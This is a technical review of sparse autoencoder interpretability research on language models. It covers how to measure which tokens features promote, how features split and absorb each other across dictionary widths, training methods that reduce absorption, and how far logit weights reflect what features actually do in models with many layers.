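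Token set enrichment analysis revealed the broader pattern. The method comes from genetics, where researchers test whether a known group of genes is unusually active. It starts with a set of tokens chosen in advance, such as the 2,775 all-capitals tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. It then goes down the feature's ranked list of tokens, from most promoted to most suppressed, adding to a running total for each token in the set and subtracting for each token outside it. The amounts added and subtracted are scaled so that the total ends at zero. The enrichment score is the total's largest distance from zero along the way.

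For example, suppose a list of ten tokens has three members of the set, at ranks 1, 2 and 4. Going down the list, each member adds 1/3 to a running total and each of the other seven tokens subtracts 1/7. The total reaches 0.67 after the second token, drops to 0.52 after the third and peaks at 0.86 after the fourth. If the three members were spread evenly down the list, the total would stay much closer to zero.

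The test finds only sets that someone has thought of, and a high score doesn't prove that the set describes the feature. Feature 2896 scored highly for common boys' names, but it also promotes titles such as "Mr" and suppresses words associated with women. Overlapping sets also make the scores harder to interpret. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, as expected, since many English verbs use the same word for both.

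To study splitting, the token sets would have to be at least as fine as the child features. A single set of mathematical nouns couldn't distinguish A/0/341 from its relatives, but separate sets for algebra, physics and machine learning might. Another option is to use the tokens a child promotes as the set and check where they rank in the parent's list. If averaging has diluted them, they should still rank above most of the vocabulary, even if none is in the parent's top ten.

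### Removing the feature and counting what changes

All these measures use logit weights, so in a deeper model they miss whatever a feature does through later layers. Gao and colleagues measured the full effect by ablation. Working at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, they removed one feature at one token and recorded the change in every logit at that position and later ones, 16 positions in all. At each position they subtracted the median change, which has no effect on the probabilities. This gives a list of changes $\delta_1, \delta_2, \ldots$ with one entry for each of the $V$ tokens at each of the $T = 16$ positions. Their measure of how widely the effect spreads is

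$$\frac{1}{VT}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum_m |\delta_m|\right)^2}{\sum_m \delta_m^2}$$

If 100 entries change by the same amount and the rest don't change, the second fraction is 100, whatever the amount. The formula therefore estimates the share of entries that a feature affects, and a lower value means a sparser effect.

The features scored 10–14%. Removing a single coordinate of the residual stream gave 60%, close to the 64% expected for random numbers. So features have much more concentrated effects than arbitrary coordinates, but 10% of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is still about 5,000 tokens per position. The score also depends on how long an effect lasts, since a feature that changed the logits at only one of the 16 positions could score at most 6.25%. The typical feature must therefore have affected predictions further ahead as well.

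The results depend on $k$, the number of features that may be active at once. Effects became sparser as $k$ increased, but the trend reversed when $k$ reached 512, close to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. If a narrow and a wide dictionary also differ in $k$, comparing them doesn't separate the effect of width from the effect of $k$.

Gao and colleagues also varied dictionary width and found that features in wider dictionaries generally had sparser effects. This is the closest thing to evidence across whole dictionaries that predictions narrow. But they didn't match parent features with the finer features they split into, and a wider dictionary also contains features for new concepts, which could lower the score without any splitting.

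Interference can distort this measure too. For the made-up features' logit weights, it gives 56% for the feature that promotes 20 tokens, 29% for the one that promotes 200 and 14% for the one that promotes 2,000, although the feature that promotes the fewest tokens should score lowest. The small random changes add up across the vocabulary, and the feature with the fewest promoted tokens stands out least against them. Lower scores in wider dictionaries could therefore mean that features promote fewer tokens, or that their promoted tokens stand out more from the noise.

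### A protocol for comparing parents with children

A reasonable test would combine several measures, since no single one is enough. It is best to start with a one-layer model, or the last MLP of a deeper one, because logit weights are most reliable there.

1. Train dictionaries of several widths on the same activations, with the same sparsity setting and several random seeds, since a child can be missing from a particular run by chance.
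2. Leave out features that fire too rarely to compare. For each remaining feature in the wider dictionary, find the features in the narrower one that fire on most of its tokens, and on far more of them than chance would predict. Allow several parents, and use decoder cosine as a second check. Put features with no parent in a separate group.
3. Check whether the parent has survived in the wider dictionary. Peng and colleagues count a feature as recovered if its activations agree well with another's by the F1 score, which is high only if each fires on most of the other's tokens.
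4. Multiply each feature's logit weights by its typical activation on the child's tokens. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* argues, a split feature may simply carry a weaker copy of the original effect, and this step would reveal it. Then count the tokens that stand out from the noise, and record how many the parent and child share.
5. On the child's tokens, compute the count $N$ from the attribution scores of both features.
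6. On a sample of the same tokens, remove the parent's contribution and the child's in separate runs, and compare which next-token probabilities change.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with each child paired with an unrelated feature that fires about as often as its parent, to see how much narrowing appears without any family relationship.

A child's predictions would count as narrower than its parent's if the child promotes fewer tokens in step 4 and has a lower $N$ in step 5, with both differences clearly larger than in the unrelated pairs. If the child promotes just as many tokens but different ones, its predictions have become more specialised but not narrower.

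No published study appears to have made this comparison at scale. Bricken and colleagues matched features by activation and published the logit effects of every feature, but they compared the tokens promoted by parent and child features in only a few examples. Peng and colleagues matched features across dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features, but the embedding models they studied do not predict next tokens.

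## Do the general and specific features divide the work cleanly?

When a dictionary contains both a general feature and more specific versions of it, the general feature often fails to fire in some cases where it should, and a specific feature fires instead. The specific feature then supplies the general feature's contribution as well as its own. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Because of it, a specific feature's token list can include tokens that reflect the general concept, while the general feature's list doesn't show the cases where it fails to fire.

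Some divisions are clean. In one SAE for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L", so anyone who finds both can see which cases each covers.

Bussmann and colleagues found a less tidy division in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Their 300-feature SAE has a feature for female words, which fires on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The corresponding feature in a 1,000-feature SAE still fires on female words in general, but not on "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own features.

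### Why sparsity rewards the exceptions

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length one, $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{s}$. Every token "short" also starts with S, so its activation vector is $\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s}$. An SAE can rebuild this vector perfectly in two ways:

- A general feature with direction $\mathbf{g}$ and a specific one with direction $\mathbf{s}$ both fire at 1, for a total activation of 2.
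- A single feature with direction $(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s})/\sqrt{2}$ fires at 1.41, and the general feature stays off.

Using one feature lowers the L1 penalty on this token by 29% and, as in ordinary splitting, takes up one fewer place in a TopK SAE. Other words that start with S are unaffected, because the general feature still fires on them. If 25 of 100 tokens start with S and 5 of those are "short", the total activation falls from 30 to about 27 with no loss of accuracy.

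Partial absorption also saves something. If the specific feature takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction, the total activation on "short" is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

The total falls steadily from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$, so there is no minimum partway where training would stop. Chanin and colleagues prove the equivalent result for decoder directions that can change length, where the total falls from 2 to 1.

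For the general feature to stay off on "short", its encoder direction has to change from $\mathbf{g}$ to $\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s}$. On an ordinary S-word the encoder still gives 1, but on "short" it gives $(\mathbf{g}-\mathbf{s})\cdot(\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{s})=0$. The decoder direction remains $\mathbf{g}$, and since logit weights come from the decoder alone, they stay the same however many exceptions the general feature has.

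The general feature doesn't disappear altogether, presumably because no dictionary is large enough to include a separate feature for every word that starts with S. The common words get their own features, and the general feature covers the rest.

Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of them could occur only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed arrangement. Partial absorption occurred even without a strict hierarchy. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the SAE's general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs that contained both. When the general feature varied in strength, the SAE's general feature fired at only 0.22 on inputs that contained both at full strength, which is weak enough to be easy to dismiss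 as noise.

### The word "short"

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose a concept with known right answers, the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. Marking the answers takes hardly any judgement, and the model is good at the task.

They also trained linear probes on the residual stream at the word in question, to check whether the activations contained information about the letter at all. These probes are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe correctly classifies an S-word but the SAE's "starts with S" feature doesn't activate, the information was present and the feature failed to detect it.

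One of the SAEs has about 16,000 features and decomposes the residual stream at layer 3. Its feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. As a classifier for such words, it has an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. In a sample prompt, it fires on a series of S-words but not on " short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead.

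On " short", feature 1085 adds about as much of the S direction to the residual stream as feature 6510 usually does on S-words. The cosine similarity between feature 1085's decoder direction and the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the similarity for feature 6510, but feature 1085 is about five times as active on " short" as feature 6510 usually is on S-words.

The researchers then ablated the features active on " short" one at a time and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. Removing feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by well under 0.5. A drop of 6 reduces the odds of S relative to a typical wrong letter by a factor of about 400.

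Feature 1085 presumably also carries information about the meaning of "short", which might have affected the answer. To rule this out, the researchers projected the probe direction out of the feature and repeated the ablation with what was left. The large effect disappeared, so the model got the first letter from the S component inside the "short" feature.

This effect is indirect, so it differs from a logit weight. The researchers changed the activations at the word "short" in layer 3, but the model outputs the letter at a later token, after attention has moved the spelling information there at around layer 18. The experiment shows that a specific feature can serve the same function as the general feature, but it doesn't show which tokens feature 1085 promotes directly.

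### How common is absorption?

To count cases like "short" across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the comparison into a metric:

1. Find the SAE features that represent a given first letter. If adding another feature raises the F1 score of a combined classifier by more than 0.03, count it as part of a split, as with the two features for "l" and "L".
2. Collect the tokens on which the probe is right but all of these features are silent, taking a random 200 if there are more.
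3. Estimate the effect of ablating each other feature on those tokens. Record an absorption if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly as starting with that letter.

They applied it to the published Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and to SAEs they had trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. These included L1 and TopK designs. Absorption occurred in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, and it varied widely from letter to letter.

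In a later test of the same kind, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 in a 65,536-feature SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features per token. This means that on nearly half the tokens where the probe found the right letter, a feature for something else was active in place of the letter's feature. The SAE used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features across a batch but lets the number vary from token to token.

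These rates probably understate absorption. The metric doesn't count cases where the general feature fires weakly, or where two specific features together take its place. It also stops at layer 17, because after that the model has copied the spelling information elsewhere, so ablation at the original word has little effect.

First letters may be an unusually bad case. "Short" always starts with S, whereas a topic such as algebra overlaps with neighbouring topics less regularly. The toy experiments suggest that looser relations produce partial absorption, but the rate of 0.49 can't be assumed to hold for topic features without measuring it.

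### What absorption does to a token list

The female-words feature makes a convenient example, with invented numbers. Suppose the "female" direction adds 2 to the logits of words such as "she" and "her", and the "Lily" direction adds 3 to tokens that often follow that particular name. At the token "Lily", the features would contribute as follows:

| Promoted tokens | Clean: female feature | Clean: Lily feature | Absorbed: female feature | Absorbed: Lily feature |
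|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely after any female name | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Likely after "Lily" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Absorption changes which feature the predictions are attributed to, but not the totals or the predictions themselves. With absorption, the Lily feature's list contains "she" and "her", so a reader would reasonably conclude that the feature predicts female pronouns. It does, but only because the SAE moved that effect from another feature.

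Absorption makes it harder to compare a child feature with its parent. A child that has absorbed the general direction shares more promoted tokens with the parent than a child that fires alongside an intact general feature. Two SAEs for the same model could therefore show different amounts of narrowing in their predictions only because one has more absorption.

The female feature's list of predictions is misleading in a different way. It correctly shows what the feature adds when it fires, but a reader will assume that it applies after every female name. The usual examples on a feature's page don't correct this impression, because they show only the texts where the feature is most active. Finding the names that the feature misses requires testing it on a separate list of names.

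Absorption also makes ablation underestimate a concept's effect. Removing the female feature at "Lily" changes nothing because the feature is already off, even though the concept still raises "she" and "her" by 2. If absorption affects half of all female names and the concept has an equally large effect at each, removing the general feature has, on average, half the concept's effect. The attribution score underestimates it too, because the score is zero wherever a feature is inactive.

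An editing experiment by Chanin and colleagues fits this account. They tried to make Gemma name a different first letter for a word by switching off the feature for the true letter and setting the feature for a new letter to its usual strength. The edit succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because another feature still supplies the S for a word like "short". The edits also worked better in the 16,000-feature SAEs than in the 65,000-feature ones, where absorption is more common.

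Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap in the one-layer model. Their Arabic script feature, A/1/3450, doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", where another feature fires instead. The high share of Arabic among the feature's strong activations couldn't reveal this gap, because that share is measured only on tokens where the feature fires.

It is harder to tell whether the "al-" gap is absorption. It would be if the "al-" feature's decoder direction included a general Arabic component. But "al-" could also plausibly have its own feature because it comes before nouns and adjectives and so favours particular continuations. The promoted tokens don't distinguish these explanations, since any feature that predicts what follows "al-" will promote Arabic characters. A probe for Arabic script, used as Chanin and colleagues used their letter probes, might distinguish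 them.

### Narrow dictionaries blend features instead

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary gets wider, but narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that if an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features, it mixes some of the missing feature into the one it has, which they call hedging.

In the "short" example, suppose the SAE has a single feature for both directions, with "starts with S" ($\mathbf{g}$) present on 25% of tokens and "short" ($\mathbf{s}$) on 5%. If the feature points along $\mathbf{g}$, the average squared error is 0.05, all from the missing $\mathbf{s}$. The best direction adds about 0.24 of $\mathbf{s}$ for each unit of $\mathbf{g}$, which lowers the error to 0.038. This makes the SAE's reconstruction of the other S-words slightly worse, but their total error rises by less than the error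 on "short" falls. In a toy experiment with these frequencies, the trained feature contained about a quarter as much of the specific direction as of the general one.

A larger L1 penalty doesn't prevent hedging, because the mixed feature fires on exactly the same tokens as the pure one. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity.

A hedged feature therefore predicts a blended list of tokens. In the invented example, a hedged female feature would add about 0.7 to the tokens that follow "Lily", even when the name is "Mary" or "Sue". This resembles the averaging that puts a parent's direction between those of its children, except that here the general concept has its own direction and the SAE mixes other directions into it.

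The missing feature can also enter with a negative sign, as it did when two features occurred together less often than chance would predict. Some of a feature's suppressed tokens may therefore belong to another concept that the dictionary has no room for. When the two features were independent, the SAE's learned feature contained none of the missing one, but the SAE's bias included the missing direction at its average strength. The bias is always present and doesn't appear in any feature's token list.

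To measure hedging in real models, the researchers trained an SAE, added 64 new features and continued training. They also continued training a copy without the new features. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift, relative to the copy, more along the new features' directions than along random ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer than in wider ones. It shrank with width but was still above zero at 65,536 features, the widest they tried.

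In one case, adding a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features produced one for stylesheets linked in web pages. The existing feature whose decoder direction lost the largest component along the new direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used mostly, but not only, for linking stylesheets. This is a small split observed as it happens. The "rel" feature's logit weights must have changed too, unless the lost component had no effect on the output, but the paper doesn't compare the tokens it promoted before and after.

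| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger in | narrow dictionaries | wide dictionaries |
| General feature's list | includes tokens of the missing specific feature | stays the same |
| General feature's firing | shifts slightly with the mixed direction | has gaps |
| Specific feature's list | no such feature yet | includes the general feature's tokens |

Hedging and absorption can both affect a study of splitting, because it compares a parent feature from a narrow dictionary with a child feature from a wide one. Hedging puts some of the child's tokens in the parent's list, and absorption puts some of the parent's tokens in the child's. Both make the lists more alike than the underlying concepts are, which could hide some of the narrowing from parent to child.

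### Training against absorption

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE prevents most absorption by nesting dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 features. If the female feature in the smallest dictionary didn't fire on "Lily", a Lily feature in a larger dictionary couldn't correct the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error, so the general feature has to keep firing.

At 40 active features per token, this reduced the absorption rate on first letters from 0.49 to 0.05. The SAE also needed only one feature per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, its reconstruction explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. In the children's stories model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a female-words feature without holes and separate features for Lily and Sue.

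However, the inner dictionaries are narrow, which makes them prone to hedging. A Matryoshka SAE may therefore replace a general feature that has exceptions with one that has a blended token list. *Feature Hedging* reports attempts to balance these two distortions by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 made the distortions almost cancel out. In Gemma-2-2B, a Matryoshka SAE that gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one outperformed both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks. Chanin and colleagues don't expect any single setting to remove both distortions, because the right balance differs between features.

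Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, change the penalty instead of the dictionary. The L1 penalty adds up activations one token at a time. Their extra term takes each feature's activations across a whole batch, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. In the earlier batch of 100 tokens, with 25 S-words of which 5 are "short", the two arrangements compare like this:

| | Total activation (L1) | Sum of the two features' batch norms |
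|---|---|---|
| Clean division | 25 + 5 = 30 | √25 + √5 = 7.2 |
| Absorption | 20 + 7.1 = 27.1 | √20 + √10 = 7.6 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty, while a clean division lowers the batch term. To avoid merging unrelated features, the method multiplies the batch term by the squared cosine similarity between each feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's, which makes the penalty zero when the two are perpendicular. The proof that this discourages absorption depends on a condition about the strength of the features involved, which held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs the researchers checked.

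Over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B with 100 active features per token, the average absorption rate was 0.191 for BatchTopK, 0.066 with the new penalty and 0.036 for Matryoshka. The new penalty removes about two thirds of BatchTopK's absorption, less than Matryoshka does, but without making the reconstruction worse.

A third approach builds the hierarchy into the SAE. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), each specific feature has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent fires. A Lily feature under a female-words feature could then never fire without it, but the parent might still fire very weakly, since the rule only requires its activation to be above zero. On GPT-2 Small, absorption and splitting were about as low as for Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstruction was better. Features under the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered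 different cases.

Cao and colleagues also show that one feature can fire whenever another does without being its parent. One of their features fires mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning", but fires weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a separate feature for those political words looked like its child. To rule out such cases, they require both features' decoder directions to point towards the child's concept, as found by a linear probe. This check would be useful in any study that compares the predictions of parents and children.

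### Did anyone check the predictions?

Some tests of these methods measure how well the whole dictionary preserves the model's output. Jin and colleagues, for example, replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the next-token probabilities with the originals. On a scale where 1 means no change and 0 means the result is as bad as setting the activations to zero, BatchTopK scored 0.962, the new penalty 0.963 and Matryoshka 0.960. Such a test can't detect absorption, because moving a contribution from one feature to another doesn't change the reconstruction.

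They also tested whether features can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. The new penalty did about as well as plain BatchTopK on this test, even though it had much less absorption. Like Bussmann and colleagues and Cao and colleagues, they don't report whether the general and specific features promote more sensible sets of tokens once absorption is reduced.

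Zhang and colleagues come closer to that question in *HiPACE*, which offers an analysis and not a remedy. Confusingly, *HiPACE* uses "absorption" for nearly the reverse case, in which the features for apple, banana and pear collapse into a single direction for fruit. Suppose $k$ of the children are present at once, and each consists of the shared direction plus a distinctive part of length $\alpha$. Separate features rebuild the activation exactly, at a cost of $\lambda$ for each active feature. The single shared direction costs only $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. It is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

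$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. The formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings. The threshold has no finite value for $k=1$, because the penalty for a lone child is $\lambda$ either way and the shared direction only adds error. The features for "the" in different fields mostly fire one at a time, so this mechanism would not make an SAE merge them if it has room for all of them.

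In the same work, adding a family's shared direction to the residual stream at layer 6 of Pythia-160m raised the logits of words for the parent category, and subtracting it lowered them. Adding the direction for a single child raised them by the same median amount. We would expect this if the apple direction contains the fruit direction, as an absorbing feature's direction does. But the test covered only words for the parent category, so it can't show whether the apple direction also promotes a narrower set of tokens that the fruit direction doesn't.

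## Do logit weights predict what a feature does in a model with many layers?

Near the output of a deep model, logit weights are usually a fair guide to which tokens a feature promotes. They become unreliable in earlier layers because they measure only the feature's direct effect on the logits, and the layers in between can change or cancel the feature's overall effect. In the early layers of some models, the tokens with the highest logit weights are mostly the words the feature fires on. When such a feature splits, the finer features can have narrower lists of top tokens than the original even if their predictions are no narrower.

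### What the weights leave out

Many SAEs for larger models rebuild the residual stream. Suppose such an SAE has a feature at layer $\ell$ with activation $f$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$. Removing the feature subtracts $f\mathbf{d}$ from the residual vector. Every later layer $m$ then receives a slightly different input, so what it adds changes from $\Delta_m$ to $\Delta'_m$. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the logits change by

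$$-f\,W_U\,\mathbf{d} \;+\; W_U\sum_{m>\ell}(\Delta'_m-\Delta_m)$$

The first term is the feature's direct effect, and logit weights describe only this part. The total effect is the sum of both terms. In the one-layer model, no layer follows the MLP, so the second term is zero.

If the change is small, each later layer responds roughly linearly, and one can write its response as a matrix $A_m$. At a single token position, the total effect per unit of activation is then

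$$W_U\,(I+A_L)\cdots(I+A_{\ell+1})\,\mathbf{d}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $L$ is the last layer. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each choice of which later layers to pass through and which to skip. After layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 13 layers remain, so there are $2^{13}$ or 8,192 terms, and the logit weights use one of them. Many of the others may be negligible, but the decoder direction alone doesn't reveal which.

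Later layers can act on a feature's contribution in several ways. An MLP can turn a representation of the current word into a prediction of the word that usually follows it. Attention can carry the contribution to a later token, as it did when the "short" feature in layer 3 affected the spelling answer. Some features mainly change which earlier tokens attention reads from. Each attention and MLP block also normalises its input, so the same contribution has less effect where the rest of the residual vector is long.

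Later components may also compensate for a missing feature. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of "theorem", and a later neuron adds 1.5 whenever "theorem" isn't already favoured. Removing the feature switches the neuron on, so the logit falls by only 0.5. The ablation correctly measures what happens without the feature, but it understates how much the feature added to the logit in the normal run.

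Later layers tend to have more influence on a change made early in the model. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the residual vector of Llama-3-8B with an SAE's reconstruction at one layer at a time. When they did this at layer 4, the model kept its top prediction in less than 1% of cases, compared with 67% at layer 30. The early SAEs were less accurate, but the next one or two layers also made their errors much worse. From layer 24 onwards, the errors hardly grew.

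The test may exaggerate the damage in early layers, because it kept only the largest activations on each token, even if the SAE was trained with a different rule. The damage also depended much less on depth in GPT-2 Small, so the pattern isn't universal.

### How many features have a coherent token list?

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng counted the features whose logit weights promote a recognisable group of tokens. They scored every feature in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on how similarly its top ten tokens are spelled, how similar those tokens' embeddings are, and how strongly a few of its top 100 tokens stand out from the rest. They counted a feature only if it passed all three tests. One feature that passed, at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

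On average across layers, 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. The share was high in the early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share started near zero and rose to over 50% at the last layer.

The percentages depend on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median score of a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The average for Gemma-2-9B is 50% with the loosest cutoffs they tried and 10% with the strictest. The pattern across layers barely changes with the cutoffs, so it is more informative than the percentages themselves.

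The spelling test may also reject some features that matter for splitting. A child feature for abstract algebra could fail the test even if its predictions are sensible, because words like "quotient" and "subgroup" share few letters.

To see whether the lists reflect real effects, Liu and Deng ablated up to 100 passing features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the text on which each feature fires most strongly and recorded how much the logit of its top token changed. As a control, they removed a feature that had failed all three tests, was active on the same token and had a decoder direction of similar length. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, the feature with the coherent list changed the logit more. These are some of the medians for Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers:

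| Layer | Change from removing the coherent feature | Change from removing the control |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 2.13 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 |

Across the layers tested in both models, the medians ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for controls. A change of 0.8 multiplies or divides a token's odds by about 2.3, and a change of 7.1 by about 1,200.

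The top token of a coherent list is evidently not arbitrary, but the comparison favours the coherent features. The token comes from the coherent feature's own list, so there is no particular reason to expect the control to affect it. The coherent feature is also at its strongest on the chosen text, while the control only has to be active. Liu and Deng report the size of the change without its sign, so the result doesn't show whether removing the feature lowered the logit, as its list would suggest.

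### When the list names the input

The coherent lists in Gemma's early layers may not describe predictions. Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. If an early feature represents the current word "primary", its direction is probably close to that word's embedding. Its logit weights will then be highest for "primary", even though the model isn't predicting that word next.

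Llama-3.1-8B has separate input and output matrices, and hardly any features in its early layers have coherent output lists. Liu and Deng compared the features' encoder directions with Llama's input matrix instead, and found that coherent lists were very common in the early layers but almost absent after the first third of the model.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often the tokens with a feature's highest logit weights describe its input and how often they describe its output. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and took the top 20 such tokens for each feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they set the feature's activation to a very high value on the prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable the best-ranked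 of the 20 tokens became.

In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

A feature with a low output score can still have a sensible effect on the next token. One feature at layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005, and its five top tokens are all forms of "primary". When the researchers turned it up far enough, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The later layers produce this effect, and "school" isn't among the feature's top tokens. A feature at layer 22 whose top tokens are forms of "hair" behaves more as those tokens suggest. When the researchers turned it up moderately, the model described a girl with "her hair a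 mess".

This could mislead a study of splitting. Suppose a narrow dictionary has an early feature for levels of schooling, and a wider one splits it into a feature for "primary" and another for "secondary". The parent's list would contain both words and each child's list only one, so the predictions would seem to have narrowed. But both children might lead the model to predict "school", in which case only the range of inputs would have narrowed.

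The ablation results for layer 5 don't contradict this. Removing a "primary" feature might change the logit of "primary" by 1.36, which multiplies or divides its odds by about four. If the token's probability was one in a million before the removal, the model's prediction would barely change.

Even in late layers, the list can be a poor guide. Arad and colleagues turned features up and counted how often the listed tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was about 0.8 per continuation for features from roughly the last 40% of each model, and between 1.1 and 1.4 for the subset with high output scores. Across all layers, about 60% of features had an output score below 0.01.

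The output score is also a lenient test of a list, because only one of the 20 tokens has to become likely, on one prompt, at a strength the feature may never reach in ordinary text. A high score is therefore weak evidence about how many tokens the feature promotes.

### Features that direct attention

A feature can have a specific job that no list of output tokens would show. In attention, each token has a query and a key. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more information the first token receives from the second.

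Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices to calculate how much attention it would direct to every other feature in the dictionary. They called a feature a query specialist if ten others together received more than 95% of its attention in at least one head. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features were query specialists, compared with 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B.

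Removing a specialist typically changed the attention pattern of the predicted head 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a control that was active on the same token, depending on the layer. In the Gemma models, features' queries and keys matched most strongly in the middle layers, where coherent token lists were least common. Some middle-layer features may lack a coherent list because they mainly determine where the next layer gets its information.

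Liu and Deng suggest that splitting lowered Llama's share by reducing these attention scores. If a feature with direction $\mathbf{x}$ splits into two, with directions $\alpha\mathbf{x}$ and $(1-\alpha)\mathbf{x}$, their scores are only $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ times the original and may miss the threshold. Each feature in Llama's wider dictionary also competes with more features for attention, which could lower the share too.

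The measured scores include normalisation, which the derivation ignores. Layer norm removes a vector's length, so $\mathbf{x}$ and $\alpha\mathbf{x}$ would get the same score. Splitting into scaled copies therefore can't explain the lower share in Llama.

Individual scores could still fall if the new directions differ. Suppose $\mathbf{x}$ is the sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length that contribute equally to its score. After normalisation, each new feature would have 71% of the original score. The same calculation applies to logit weights only when the two features fire together to reconstruct what one feature reconstructed before. The children in the mathematical family mostly don't fire together in this way.

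### One feature, many effects

Logit weights give each feature a single list of token effects, which changes only in strength from one text to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether the total effect is that consistent. They used Gemma-2-2B and three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features, all for the residual stream after layer 12. Their method works like this:

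1. Collect up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active.
2. In each context, replace the residual vector with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers and record every logit.
3. Do the same again with the feature's activation set to zero.
4. Subtract one set of logits from the other to get a list of changes for the whole vocabulary.
5. Compare the lists from every pair of contexts by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size.

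If the average similarity is at least 0.80 and one direction accounts for most of the variation, the feature counts as having one consistent output direction. Step 3 always removes the same direction from the residual vector, in varying amounts, so the lists would be almost identical apart from their scale if the later layers added nothing to the direct effect.

For facts, the researchers used questions about which country a city is in. They looked for features whose values could be copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris so that the model answered "Japan", without changing other attributes of Paris such as its language. Features with fewer than eight usable contexts dropped out. These are the results for the rest:

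| | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible fact-related features | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One consistent output direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Effects mostly confined to a few dimensions | 1,078 (14%) | 424 (36%) | 530 (30%) |

Almost all the other features had effects with no clear pattern.

Hoang and colleagues also studied features involved in following instructions or patterns in the prompt, using four tasks: copying a word from earlier in a random sequence, assigning labels, completing made-up rules and translating words. They selected 239 features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, counting a feature once for each task and SAE in which it qualified. Only three had one consistent output direction, and another three had effects confined to a few dimensions.

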